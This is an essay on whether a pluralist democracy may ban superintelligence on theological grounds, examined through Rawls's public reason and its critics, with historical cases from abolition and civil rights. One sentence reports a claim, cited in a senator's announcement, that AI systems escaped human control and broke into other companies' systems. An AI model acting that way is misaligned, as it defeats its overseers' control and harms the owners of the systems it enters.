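# Religious Reasons and the Law: May a Democracy Ban Superintelligence on Theological Grounds?

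## What public reason asks of a law

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence that would outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Some people want the law to stop anyone from building it. One argument for a ban is that people could lose control of such a system, with catastrophic results. Another is that only God may make minds, so a human who tries to make one trespasses on God's work. Either argument could lead to the same statute, with the same prison sentence. The second raises the question of whether a democracy whose citizens hold many religions, or none, may justify that sentence on theological grounds. Philosophers treat this as a question about public reason, the requirement that laws be justifiable to all reasonable citizens, whatever their religion or philosophy.

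There is already a bill based on the argument from danger. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for a person who breaks the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for a company. Their definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one. It includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The case for the bill in his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is entirely about control and makes no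 appeal to God. Sanders points out that the heads of the AI companies admit they do not fully understand what they are building, and the announcement cites recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and broke into other companies' systems.

The theological argument, in short "God forbids it", takes more steps to construct. *Image and Artifact*, a Christian confessional statement on AI, supplies its main premise, that God gives each human soul directly and no technical process can manufacture life or soul. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel holds a similar view. In Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, he warns that the technology has revived an old human urge "to play God". But these are mostly claims about what people *cannot* do, and there is no need to ban something impossible.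 *Image and Artifact* also counts making computing tools as a lawful use of the dominion God gave to man, and it leaves legislation to others. A believer who wants a ban must therefore also argue that trying to make a mind is itself forbidden, whether or not it succeeds, and that the state should punish people who try.

Suppose a legislature enacts the 20-year penalty on that ground alone, and the first person convicted is an engineer who does not believe in God. She goes to prison for disobeying a command that, as far as she can tell, nobody gave. The theory of public reason is an attempt to explain what the state owes her, even if God did give the command.

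### Why the disagreement lasts

The theory starts from the fact that free institutions normally produce many conflicting views of what is true and valuable, held by reasonable people who will not come to agree. John Rawls, a political philosopher at Harvard, called this reasonable pluralism in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), which revises the account of public reason in his earlier book *Political Liberalism*. He called a wide-ranging view of this kind, such as Catholicism or Kant's moral philosophy, a "comprehensive doctrine".

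Rawls held that people can disagree reasonably, even though somebody must be mistaken on any given point, because of ordinary obstacles to agreement that he called the burdens of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* sets them out. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People weigh the same considerations differently, their concepts are vague at the edges, and their whole life experience shapes how they assess evidence and values. None of this requires stupidity or bad faith. Whether God exists and has reserved the making of minds to himself looks like about as clear a case of reasonable disagreement as one could find.

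Rawls proposed that when citizens justify fundamental political decisions to one another, they should set aside the question of which comprehensive doctrine is true and look for what is "politically reasonable", something they can address to each other as citizens. The believer owes the engineer this kind of argument even if the believer is right about God. Rawls did not argue that religious claims are false, or that believers ought to hold them less firmly.

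### Rawls's account, step by step

Rawls gave the idea five aspects, and he warned that it can look implausible if one of them drops out.

1. It applies to fundamental political questions, and only to those.
2. It applies to government officials and candidates for public office.
3. Its content comes from a family of reasonable political conceptions of justice.
4. People apply these conceptions when they discuss coercive norms that are to become law.
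5. Citizens check that the principles they draw from their conceptions satisfy the "criterion of reciprocity".

What public reason asks of a law rests mostly on reciprocity. Someone who proposes terms of cooperation as the most reasonable ones must also believe that other people, as free and equal citizens, would have good enough reason to agree to them, without anyone dominating or manipulating them or exploiting their weaker position. What matters is whether others could reasonably accept the terms, even if they don't actually accept them or think them the best available.

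Rawls illustrated the point with Michael Servetus, the theologian burned at Geneva in 1553 for heresy. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but Calvin had no reason that Servetus, as a free and equal citizen, might reasonably accept. Likewise, the engineer can understand "God forbids it", but it does not give her a reason she might reasonably accept.

Reciprocity doesn't give everyone a veto, though. Reasonable citizens, in Rawls's sense, will abide by fair terms even when these go against their own interests, provided others do too. An investor who objects to a ban on superintelligence only because it would make her shares worthless has not shown that the ban fails the test. Rawls also doesn't count the objections of people who reject equal citizenship itself, or who insist that their own truth must override it. He calls such doctrines politically unreasonable and adds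 that, within his theory, nothing more need be said. He therefore doesn't try to persuade a believer who thinks a divine command settles the law, whatever other citizens can accept.

Rawls derived a principle of legitimacy from reciprocity. Citizens exercise political power properly only when they sincerely believe that the reasons they would give for their action if they were government officials are sufficient, and when they reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons. The principle applies to particular statutes as well as to the constitution as a whole. Following it doesn't guarantee agreement or a correct result. But if officials and citizens have followed public reason and then voted, the majority's law is legitimate and binds the people who lost, including those who think it a mistake. People who lose an honest argument about public safety therefore have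 a reason to obey the law that people who lose a theological argument lack.

Rawls let people argue from any of a family of conceptions of justice, which share three features: a list of basic rights, liberties and opportunities; a special priority for these over the general good and over ideals of human excellence; and measures that give every citizen adequate means to use them. The political values in these conceptions include some named in the preamble to the United States Constitution, such as justice, domestic tranquillity, the common defence and the general welfare. Rawls also wanted each conception to be complete, so that people could use its values to answer all or nearly all fundamental questions without relying on a comprehensive doctrine.

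Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, traces such values to John Locke's "civil interests" (life, liberty, health, possessions), which every citizen needs from government whatever their beliefs about salvation. Rawls's version adds what people need in a modern democracy to take part as equals and pursue their own idea of a good life. Freeman insists that public reasons must be *shared* in this sense. It is not enough that others can follow a reason or have access to it.

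The argument from loss of control fits this list, because staying alive is plainly a civil interest. But in *Political Liberalism* Rawls also attached guidelines of inquiry to public reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they direct citizens to rely on plain truths now widely accepted and on scientific conclusions that are not controversial. Forecasts about what a superintelligence would do are controversial, so although the value behind the argument is clearly public, its factual premises need defending with evidence that others can inspect. "God forbids it" runs into trouble earlier, because its premise belongs to a comprehensive doctrine, however good the evidence for it may seem to those who hold it.

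### Where the requirement applies

Rawls applied public reason only to what he called the public political forum, which has three parts: the discourse of judges in their decisions; that of government officials, especially legislators and chief executives; and that of candidates for office and their campaign managers. This is much narrower than keeping religion out of public life, which is how people often hear the proposal. Everything else in civil society, including churches, universities, scientific societies and clubs, belongs to the "background culture". Public reason does not apply there, or to newspapers and broadcasters. A synod may condemn superintelligence on purely biblical grounds, and a newspaper may print the condemnation, without either doing anything Rawls would call uncivil.

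The other limit is on subject matter, since Rawls applied public reason to only two kinds of question. "Constitutional essentials" include which political rights and liberties a written constitution may reasonably include. "Matters of basic justice" concern the basic structure of society, including questions of economic and social justice that a constitution does not cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his statement in *Political Liberalism* that on other questions citizens and legislators may properly vote their comprehensive views and "need not justify by public reason why they vote as they do".

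In theory, that leaves a large opening for the theological argument. If a ban on a technology were ordinary legislation, like fishing quotas, a legislator could vote for it because God forbids the technology and owe nobody a further explanation. It is disputed whether a ban that carries 20 years in prison can count as ordinary. Some critics doubt that anyone can separate ordinary legislation from the rest, since almost everything a government does affects somebody's liberties or resources.

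### Bringing religion in: the proviso and conjecture

Rawls allowed religious speech even inside the forum, on fundamental questions. Under what he called the proviso, people may introduce reasonable comprehensive doctrines into political discussion at any time, provided that in due course someone presents proper political reasons sufficient to support whatever the doctrines are said to support. His example is the parable of the Good Samaritan. A politician may tell the story in a speech about help for the poor, but she must go on to defend the policy by political values, such as a principle of justice that gives special concern to the worst off.

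Rawls acknowledged that he left open whether the political reasons must be given the same day or can come a year later, and whether the person who quoted scripture must give them or a colleague can. He thought no set of rules could settle these questions in advance and asked only for good faith and good sense. He also saw a positive case for allowing religious arguments into political debate. When citizens on opposite sides of a bitter question, such as public money for church schools, begin to doubt each other's loyalty to the constitution, each side can explain how its deepest beliefs support it, and the suspicion may ease.

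The proviso requires political reasons that are sufficient to support the proposal without any help from religious ones. Suppose a legislator wants to ban superintelligence permanently because he believes only God should make minds, and he offers as his public reason that nobody knows how to control such a system. That reason supports a ban only for as long as nobody knows how. If engineers solved the control problem, he would still have his theological argument but no longer the political one. To satisfy the proviso, he would need political reasons for a permanent ban, or he would have to propose a more limited one.

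A believer need not be moved by the public reason he gives for a law. Rawls wrote that political values must not be "puppets manipulated from behind the scenes by comprehensive doctrines", but his only test for this distortion was whether the resulting *ordering* of the political values is itself unreasonable. A hidden religious motive therefore does not spoil a good public argument. A legislator would act wrongly, however, if he offered the argument from loss of control while privately thinking it too weak to justify the law, since legitimacy requires him to believe that his stated reasons suffice.

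Rawls described two further ways of speaking about doctrines in politics. Neither is public reasoning, though he thought both could strengthen it. In "declaration", people state their own doctrine and show how it leads them to endorse a reasonable political conception. In "conjecture", the speaker argues from what she believes to be someone else's doctrine and tries to show its adherents that they can endorse a reasonable political conception after all. Rawls required her to say openly that she does not assert the premises and to explain what she is trying to do.

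*Image and Artifact* is good material for a conjecture. An atheist could point out to people who accept the statement that it disclaims any attempt to settle questions that belong to the legislator or the magistrate. She could then suggest that their own faith leaves them free to accept a law on AI that rests on civil reasons alone. Rawls had the same kind of argument in mind when he wrote that a religious doctrine may regard the constitutional protection of other people's freedom as a limit God sets on its followers' freedom.

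A secular campaigner may be tempted to tell a congregation that Genesis supports her bill. Her argument has the form of Rawls's conjecture, but conjecture aims to reconcile people to shared terms of argument, while she is seeking votes for a policy. Even if she is honest about her unbelief, she must still give public reasons for the bill, because Rawls denied that one can justify a law by giving each group a separate justification. A rival "convergence" view of public reason would allow her to do so if each citizen had a sufficient reason of their own.

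### Public does not mean secular

Rawls held that comprehensive doctrines, whether religious or not, are too broad to serve as public reasons. He defined secular reason as reasoning in terms of the nonreligious ones, and he put moral philosophies on a level with religion. He therefore rejected the common view that public reason means keeping religion out of lawmaking and using secular arguments.

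For example, Rawls counted political autonomy, meaning legal independence and an equal share in political power, as a public value. He excluded moral autonomy, the ideal John Stuart Mill recommended of a life spent critically examining one's own deepest aims, because many religious citizens reasonably reject it. Similarly, some philosophers defended laws against homosexual relations with reflective arguments about the human good that never mentioned God. Rawls treated those arguments the same way he treated an appeal to sin. He thought lawmakers should ask whether the laws infringe the civil rights of free and equal citizens.

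On Rawls's version, public reason applies to atheists too, though they sometimes assume otherwise. In the debate about superintelligence, it rules out some secular arguments on both sides. Someone might want a ban because human beings ought to remain the most excellent minds on Earth, and that excellence is worth protecting for its own sake. Someone else might oppose a ban because the spread of intelligence through the universe is the highest good, and a human veto on it would be a crime against the cosmos. Neither argument relies on God, but both fail Rawls's test, as the preacher's does.

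Religious people can argue in public reason, even for laws with religious content, because the test applies only to the reasons they offer. Rawls's historical example is the Virginia debate of 1784–85 over Patrick Henry's bill to fund teachers of the Christian religion. Henry argued that Christian knowledge tends to correct morals and preserve the peace of society. He did not argue that Christianity was true. James Madison replied that orderly society did not need an establishment, and he cited the prosperity of Pennsylvania, which had none. Rawls thought that, with some care, most of the arguments on both sides could count as public reason. He also admitted Catholic ideas of the common good and solidarity when their holders express them in terms of political values.

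### A duty that no court enforces

Rawls called the obligation to explain one's political positions in this way the duty of civility. He emphasized that it is a moral duty, not a legal one, because a legal duty would be incompatible with freedom of speech. A state that fined legislators for quoting Leviticus would be denying one of the basic liberties that public reason exists to protect.

So the sanction for violating public reason is political. Rawls wrote that citizens do their part by repudiating officials and candidates who violate it, which in practice means voting against them. It also follows that a law is not void merely because it was passed for purely religious reasons. A country's constitution may forbid such a law, and judges may strike it down, but they do so under that constitution's text and precedents. Rawls would object that the people who passed the law had wronged their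 fellow citizens.

### Why accept any of this?

If God really does forbid the making of minds, a believer can fairly ask why he should leave the most important fact out of the argument. Defenders of public reason give several answers, and some support broader requirements than others.

The most widely endorsed argument for public reason appeals to respect. The philosopher Charles Larmore argues that forcing people to comply for reasons they could not reasonably accept treats them merely as objects of coercion and bypasses their capacity to think. On this view, the law needs a shared reason because it can send the engineer to prison. The argument also extends the requirement further than Rawls did. If coercion is what requires a shared reason, then nearly every criminal statute needs one, fundamental or not, which leaves little room for theological votes on ordinary laws.

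Others appeal to civic friendship, holding that giving one another acceptable reasons is part of what makes a political community worth belonging to, much as candour is part of a friendship. Rawls described reciprocity as specifying a relation of civic friendship. But a believer may value that relation and still think it counts for little beside a command of God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that this rationale remains one of the less developed.

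The third answer is justice. If society is a fair system of cooperation between equals, its basic terms have to be justifiable from a standpoint that all of them share, and terms that rest on one group's contested doctrine are unfair to the rest. Freeman's example is school prayer. Few people who defend it because the local majority wants it would accept the teaching of atheism in a town where the majority wanted that. A Christian who would imprison the engineer for offending God should likewise ask whether he would accept a law, passed by an atheist majority, that imprisoned him for teaching children that machines have no souls. If he would call that law an abuse of power, he already has the idea of reciprocity.

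### One sentence, four speakers

Under public reason, whether "God forbids it" is an acceptable argument for a law depends on who makes it and where. This section assumes that a ban on superintelligence raises a fundamental question.

A preacher may make this argument from the pulpit without qualifying it or later offering a public reason, because her church belongs to the background culture. She may also tell her congregation that working for an AI company is a sin. If she runs for the Senate, she speaks in the public political forum and must offer public reasons as well. Rawls took this distinction, between a religious leader who preaches and one who runs for office or leads a major political movement, from the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt.

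Although voters cast their ballots in private and need not explain them, Rawls asked them to think of themselves as if they were legislators, and to consider which statutes they would find it most reasonable to enact for reasons that satisfy reciprocity. A voter whose only reason for a ban is "God forbids it" falls short of the duty of civility. If the voter also sincerely thinks that the danger to human life justifies the ban, he has met the duty, and he may go on believing that the divine command is the deeper reason. The case is harder when a voter finds the public arguments evenly balanced, with good experts on both sides. Rawls held that even then citizens must vote for the ordering of political values that they sincerely think most reasonable, and that letting faith break the tie violates reciprocity because it falls back on a comprehensive doctrine.

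The proviso applies to a legislator. She may say "God forbids it" in a floor debate, and her honesty may help colleagues understand her. But political reasons must follow in due course. She must believe them, and they must be enough to justify the ban without the religious reason. If none come, she has broken no law and her vote still counts, but she has used power over citizens like the engineer without a reason they could reasonably accept, and Rawls would want voters to hold that against her.

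Rawls wrote that public reason applies more strictly to judges than to anyone else, and he described their task as deciding cases by precedent, recognized canons of interpretation and other legal grounds. Even if the legal arguments on each side seemed equal, the judge who hears the engineer's appeal would violate her duty by settling it on her own political views, and "God forbids it" would be no better a reason to keep the engineer in prison.

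## Abolition and civil rights: the case for religious argument in politics

Some of the most admired campaigners in American history seem to have broken the rules of public reason. The abolitionists, who from the 1830s demanded the immediate end of slavery, mostly argued that slavery was a sin. Martin Luther King Jr., the Baptist minister who led the movement against racial segregation in the 1950s and 1960s, often spoke like a biblical prophet. Both movements helped produce laws that nearly everyone now considers just. If a theory implies that these campaigners should have kept God out of their arguments, most people will conclude that the theory is flawed.

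Defenders of Rawls accept this. In *Public Reason and Abolitionist Dissent* (1994), the law professor David Richards agrees that a liberal theory that condemned these movements would be "fundamentally inadequate to its task", but he denies that Rawls's theory condemns them.

### King's two languages

In April 1963 police in Birmingham, Alabama, arrested King for defying a court order against demonstrations. Eight white clergymen published an open letter calling his tactics "untimely and unwise". King replied from his cell in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), which explained how he could break some laws while urging people to obey others.

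Part of King's explanation is theological. A just law, he wrote, "squares with the moral law or the law of God". He took from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas the principle that a human law not rooted in eternal and natural law is unjust. He applied this principle to segregation, arguing that laws that degrade human personality are unjust and that segregation "distorts the soul and damages the personality". He also drew on the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber to argue that segregation replaces an "I-thou" relationship with an "I-it" one and so reduces people to things.

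Other arguments in the letter are constitutional, and an atheist could accept them without relying on Aquinas. King reminded his critics that his movement urged everyone to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against segregated schools. He called a law unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority without being bound by it itself, or if officials have kept the minority from voting on it, as officials in Alabama had. He also objected that Birmingham was using an ordinary rule about parade permits to deny citizens their First Amendment right to assemble and protest.

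Scholars disagree about whether the constitutional steps in King's argument can stand alone. *The Idea(l) of Public Reason*, by Jonas Brandt, sets out both positions and sides with Rawls's critics. The political scientists Justin Dyer and Kevin Stuart argue that King's case for civil rights starts from a theological conception of the person, and that his case for disobedience depends on a divine law. They say that Rawls either misread King's letter or has "hollowed out" public reason until little remains. Daniel Dombrowski replies in Rawls's defense that King also appealed to Socrates, Kant and the Bill of Rights, and that King's listeners could easily have worked out the public meaning of his theology.

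Dyer and Stuart are probably right about how King reached his conclusions. But on Rawls's later view, how a speaker reached a conclusion doesn't matter as long as sufficient political reasons for it are also given. King gives such reasons for the injustice of segregation in the letter itself. The duty to *disobey* is harder to separate from Augustine and Aquinas, although Rawls had his own account of civil disobedience as an appeal to political principles of justice in a nearly just society.

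### Rawls's answer, in 1993 and 1997

Rawls changed his mind about how to accommodate these movements. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he adopted what he called the inclusive view. Citizens should normally argue fundamental questions from political values alone, but they may bring in their religious reasons where doing so strengthens the ideal of public reason. He had in mind a society that is deeply divided over constitutional essentials and not "well ordered", meaning roughly that its members don't yet share and live by principles of justice. He allowed religious argument there as an exception, to help make the society just.

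Rawls thought the abolitionists met this condition. Michael Sandel (1994), reviewing *Political Liberalism*, quotes him as saying that they did not go against public reason provided they thought, "or on reflection would have thought", that religious reasons were needed to give enough strength to the political conception to be realized later. He was more relaxed about King, writing in a passage Brandt quotes that religious doctrines were important in King's appeals but "fully support constitutional values".

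In his wide view of 1997, Rawls dropped the emergency condition and relied on the proviso alone, in just and unjust societies alike. He held that the abolitionists and the civil rights movement had fulfilled the proviso, however much they stressed their religious roots, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values. He admitted in a footnote that he did not know whether they saw themselves this way. He wrote that they could have, and that they would have "had they known and accepted the idea of public reason". That last claim adds little, since nearly anyone who accepted the idea would try to comply with it.

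A 2015 essay in the conservative journal Public Discourse claims that Rawls made the exception to avoid the embarrassment of condemning King. It points out that he accepted King's religious arguments for racial equality but excluded the philosopher John Finnis's nonreligious arguments against homosexual conduct. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Rawls judged both cases by whether political values supported the conclusion. He thought that equal basic liberties supported King's conclusion and counted against laws that made homosexual relations a crime.

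### What the abolitionists believed

Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, found the 1993 answer "puzzling", and it fits the history badly. The abolitionist movement had its roots in evangelical Protestantism. Sandel sees no reason to think that its members opposed slavery on secular grounds and used religion to win popular support, or that they were trying to prepare the way for a politics without religious argument. If anything, he suggests, they hoped that Americans who had learned to see slavery as a sin would come to see other political questions in religious terms too.

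The 1997 answer requires much less of them. They could hope for as religious a politics as they liked, provided they or their allies also gave political reasons, and Richards shows that they gave many. Theodore Weld, one of the most influential early abolitionists, wrote *The Bible Against Slavery* in 1838. In 1839 he published *American Slavery As It Is*, which sold more than 100,000 copies within a year. In it he gathered reports of slave life, largely from Southern newspapers, and set them against a long list of inalienable rights, including people's rights to their own bodies, earnings and marriages, and to worship according to conscience. He also compared the excuses for slavery with those made for religious persecution.

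Lydia Maria Child's attack on racial prejudice was hardly theological. In 1833 she argued that the condition of Black Americans, which whites cited as proof of inferiority, resulted from slavery and discrimination. Her opponents' reasoning was therefore circular. "We first crush people to the earth", she wrote, and then claim the right to trample on them because they are prostrate.

The Unitarian minister William Ellery Channing is a harder case. He held that human rights rest on the rational nature and conscience that all people share, and he followed Kant in calling each person an end in himself. Those claims are close to public reasons, or at least to the secular philosophy behind some of them. But Channing also said that people have this worth because God created them in his image. A modern reader can drop that claim and still have an argument against slavery, but Channing may not have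 thought the argument would hold without it. This matters because Rawls's principle of legitimacy requires people to believe that the political reasons they offer are sufficient.

William Lloyd Garrison, the abolitionist movement's best-known editor, fits Rawls's account less well. On 4 July 1854 he burned a copy of the Constitution in front of a crowd because it protected slavery. He had long denounced it as "a covenant with death", a phrase from Isaiah. It is a stretch to say that his doctrine supported basic constitutional values. Rawls could answer that Garrison also appealed to the Declaration of Independence, and that equality is a basic value of constitutional democracy even where a particular constitution violates it. That seems right, but it means Rawls is judging the abolitionists by an ideal constitution that the actual one contradicted at the time.

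Both sides also tend to overlook a selection problem in the example. People remember the religious arguments that won and deserved to, but slavery also had defenders in the churches. Richards quotes the Synod of South Carolina, which described enslaved people as heathens in 1834, and the men who told King to wait were clergymen like him. Secular arguments have a similar record, since nineteenth-century scientists supplied slaveholders with theories of racial inferiority. So the history gives no reason to trust a law because its supporters are devout, though it also gives no special reason to distrust religion in politics.

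### Lincoln against Douglas

Sandel's other historical case is the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, who were competing to be senator for Illinois. Douglas defended "popular sovereignty", under which the people of each western territory would decide whether to allow slavery. He argued that national policy should be neutral on the morality of slavery because Americans were bound to disagree about it and taking sides risked civil war. Lincoln replied that only a man who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to how the vote went. If slavery is wrong, he said, Douglas "cannot say people have a right to do wrong".

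To Sandel, Douglas sounds uncomfortably like a political liberal. Douglas set aside a grave moral question so that people who disagreed could go on cooperating, but whether that was sensible depended on the answer to that question. Sandel argues the same holds for abortion. If the Catholic Church is right that abortion is morally equivalent to murder, then toleration and women's equality, important as they are, may not be enough to justify leaving the choice to individuals. Sandel believes early abortion does differ morally from killing a child, but he thinks defenders of abortion rights have to argue for that difference and cannot claim to be neutral about it.

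A liberal might reply that slavery violates the ideal of free and equal citizenship found in American political culture. Sandel grants that this reply works today, after the Civil War and the civil rights movement, but in 1858 it was much less clear that it did. The Constitution counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when apportioning House seats and required the return of fugitives, and the Supreme Court had ruled in Dred Scott that African Americans were not citizens.

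Rawls rejected this objection, replying that slavery plainly violates equal basic liberties, so Lincoln's view was reasonable and Douglas's was not. He added that a people's existing institutions do not determine what counts as a political value, because political conceptions of justice are themselves moral ideas by which citizens may judge those institutions. This answers the comparison to Douglas, because Douglas was neutral about whether some people could own others, while Rawls was neutral only between doctrines that already accept equal liberty.

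But the reply has a gap, because reciprocity depends on what other people could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. Much of the dispute in the 1850s was over whether enslaved people were among those others. Rawls's method cannot start until they are included, and many abolitionists included them because of Genesis. (Critics similarly argue that public reason cannot settle whether embryos have moral status.) So religion may have done more than strengthen an already complete argument for abolition, since for many people it supplied the premise that enslaved people should be included.

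### Integrity and fairness

Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher who taught at Yale, would object to public reason even if Rawls had his history right. He argued in *Religion in the Public Square* (1997), a book-length debate with the philosopher Robert Audi, that many religious people believe their religion requires them to base their decisions about justice on it. They don't see faith and politics as separate parts of life. A rule that they must decide on some other basis therefore interferes with the practice of their religion.

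Rawls can answer much of this. He allowed religious reasons under the proviso, and he also allowed what he called "witnessing". In his example, Quakers may publicly declare the religious basis of their pacifism even after losing a vote in which everyone followed public reason, provided they accept the result as legitimate law. But he still held that they should not use political power to help impose a fundamental law for which they have only religious reasons.

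This restraint required little sacrifice from King, because his faith and the public arguments supported the same conclusions. It requires the most from someone who believes God demands a law that no public reason supports, such as a voter who wants the engineer imprisoned solely for offending God. Wolterstorff is right that restraint would compromise this voter's integrity somewhat. But the engineer also has convictions to live by, and she is the one facing 20 years in prison.

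Wolterstorff objects that Rawls's rule burdens religious citizens more than secular ones. The rule excludes secular comprehensive doctrines too, but people notice an appeal to the Bible at once, while a utilitarian can argue from her own doctrine and seem merely sensible. Brandt reports a similar objection from Omid Shabani, who thinks that asking citizens to reason as if they were legislators ends up excluding religious reasons. The unequal burden is a fair criticism of how people apply the rule. The obvious remedy is to challenge the utilitarian too, which Rawls would welcome, though this would require a more philosophical public than most countries have.

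### Audi's stricter rule

Audi, Wolterstorff's opponent in the book, wanted more restraint than Rawls did. Under his principle of secular rationale, citizens have a prima facie obligation not to support a law that restricts human conduct unless they have, and are willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for it. In the definition Rawls quotes, a secular reason is roughly one whose force does not "evidentially depend on the existence of God", on theological considerations or on religious authority. Audi added a principle of secular motivation, under which the reason should also be strong enough to motivate the person who gives it.

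Audi's rule covers ordinary laws as well as fundamental ones, and it doesn't let anyone promise a reason and supply it later. Rawls was satisfied with a believer who sincerely thinks the danger to human life would justify a ban. Audi would also ask whether the danger would have moved the believer without the theology. But Audi is more permissive in one respect. A purely philosophical argument about human excellence counts as secular, so it could pass his test even though it fails Rawls's. Rawls complained that Audi's definition of "secular" is ambiguous on this point.

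Audi and Wolterstorff disagree mainly about what respect for other citizens requires. Audi asks believers to imagine being coerced in the name of a religion they reject. He also gives them a religious reason for restraint. He says a good God would probably have made moral truths available to people who lack the right scripture, so a believer who can find no secular reason for a law has some reason to doubt that God wants it. Wolterstorff answers that in any vote the losers have to live with a law whose justification they reject. In his view, citizens show respect by listening to one another, arguing civilly, keeping to the constitution and aiming at justice, and they may do all that with whatever reasons they have.

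Wolterstorff has a point against Audi in particular. If the engineer is imprisoned because of a secular philosophy she finds as alien as Calvinism, it is hard to see why she should feel more respected. Rawls can avoid this problem because he excludes both secular philosophies and religious doctrines. The motivation principle also has an odd result for King. He had many secular reasons, but nobody can say whether he would have gone to Birmingham for those reasons alone, and it would be strange if that affected whether he was wrong to go.

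### Trying, failing and voting anyway

Christopher Eberle, in *Religious Conviction in Liberal Politics* (2002), accepts part of the case for public reason. He agrees that respect obliges citizens to *look for* a public justification for the coercive laws they support. They should also examine their own reasons critically, listen to the people they hope to coerce, and refuse to support any law that denies those people's dignity. Defenders of public reason usually add a duty of restraint, under which a citizen who does all this and finds no public justification must withhold her support. Eberle denies that respect requires this. In his view, she can still support the law without disrespecting her fellow citizens, because she has taken them seriously and made a conscientious effort to persuade them, even though she failed.

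Eberle is persuasive about character, since a citizen who looks for public reasons and finds none is plainly better than one who never looked. But public reason is also supposed to protect the person the law coerces, who gains very little from that search if the penalty is the same. Larmore's argument from respect was about the coercion itself, which a sincere apology beforehand doesn't change. Eberle would say that the engineer is coerced just the same when the law rests on public reasons she rejects. For Rawls, the difference is that she could accept those reasons without changing her religion.

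Jeffrey Stout, a scholar of religion at Princeton, draws a different lesson from the abolitionists and King, whom he counts among the high points of American democratic argument. In *Democracy and Tradition* (2004), he recommends that citizens candidly state the reasons that move them, in religious terms if that is how they think, and then engage with other people's premises to see whether those people have reasons of their own to agree. He sees this as more respectful than offering everyone the same neutral argument, since it addresses each person's particular beliefs. It also exposes religious claims to criticism. Sikka (2016), in *On Translating Religious Reasons*, similarly argues that when liberals exclude religious reasoning from public discussion, they shield it from scrutiny and so encourage its dogmatic forms.

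Most of Stout's advice about how to talk is compatible with the wide view, and his approach resembles Rawls's conjecture, in which one argues from someone else's beliefs. Stout and Rawls differ over how laws must be justified. Stout relies on the habits of democratic citizens and sets no general test for what may justify coercion. Rawls thought that without such a test, a majority could listen politely to the engineer and then jail her for blasphemy. Stout could reply that a philosopher's test would not stop a majority inclined to do that.

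### Does public reason defeat itself?

A more abstract objection, carefully stated by the philosopher Steven Wall in 2002, is that public reason does not meet its own standard. The theory holds that political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every reasonable person. But some people who seem reasonable, Wolterstorff among them, reject that principle, so if the principle applies to itself, it fails. A popular version of the objection appears in First Things' *The Myth of Public Reason*, which argues that the exclusion of comprehensive doctrines is itself a controversial comprehensive doctrine.

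Defenders of the principle can consistently reply that it applies to laws and was never meant to apply to itself. Wall answers that the principle determines which laws count as legitimate, so a person subject to those laws has as much interest in its justification as in theirs. If respect for her requires a justification of the laws that she can accept, it is not obvious why it doesn't also require one for the principle.

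In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong argues instead that public justification is owed only to reasonable people. He defines them as people who already accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens who will go on disagreeing about the good life. The agreement of people who reject those ideas isn't required, so their dissent can't show that the principle of public justification fails. Quong doesn't claim that this will persuade them. He thinks the task of political liberalism is to work out what people with liberal commitments can justify to one another.

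The definition saves the theory from contradiction but leaves it open to an objection. Joseph Raz in 1990 and David Enoch in 2015 both argued that the notion of reasonable acceptability may have no stable content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes public reason as occupying a middle ground between consent and truth. If theorists ask what actual people accept, they are back to requiring consent, which someone will always refuse. If they ask what suitably improved people would accept, they have to decide what counts as an improvement, and the more they build in, the less the result depends on acceptance. Enoch challenges those who reply as Quong does to explain why the agreement of this idealized group should matter to somebody outside it.

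Glenn Peoples (2005), in *Rawls, Religion and Rationality*, gives the worry a theological form. Many Reformed Christians believe, following Paul and Calvin, that everyone has some knowledge of God and that unbelievers suppress it. For them, arguing without God is like discussing a room with blindfolded people and leaving out everything one can see. Rawls can partly answer this, because by "reasonable" he mainly means willing to cooperate on fair terms, and both atheists and Calvinists can be. But he also expects reasonable people to accept that people who think honestly reach different religious conclusions. A Calvinist who attributes unbelief to sin can't easily accept that, even if he is an excellent neighbour who would never persecute anyone.

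It seems fairest to conclude that the self-defeat objection doesn't refute public reason, but does show that it rests on a moral commitment to free and equal citizenship that some decent people will weigh differently. Rawls said as much when he called his political conceptions "intrinsically moral ideas". (Some philosophers, including Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, keep the commitment and drop the demand for shared reasons.)

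### Extending rights and restricting conduct

Even if the critics are right about abolition and civil rights, it doesn't follow that a legislature may ban superintelligence because God forbids it. The two movements wanted the law to recognize people whose rights it had denied, whereas a ban would take away a freedom that engineers now have. Audi's principle applies only to laws that restrict conduct, so on a simple reading it doesn't cover what the abolitionists argued for.

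Extending a right to one person usually restricts another, so that reading is too simple. The Thirteenth Amendment took away slaveholders' legal power over the people they enslaved, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred restaurant owners from refusing customers because of their race. These restrictions were justified because they helped particular people, who could and did complain on their own behalf. The argument that AI could kill people has the same structure, since anyone alive could complain of the danger. In the purely theological argument, the injured party is God, and the engineer can hear God's complaint only from people who say they speak for him.

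Few critics of Rawls use the campaign against alcohol as their example, but it may be a closer precedent. It drew on the same evangelical churches as abolition and on some of the same people. Garrison edited a temperance paper before he founded his antislavery one, and Weld lectured on temperance. Its supporters also mixed talk of sin with public reasons, such as drunken violence and ruined families. In 1919 they won a constitutional amendment that banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks, and in 1933 the country repealed it.

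## Gene splicing and human cloning before American ethics commissions

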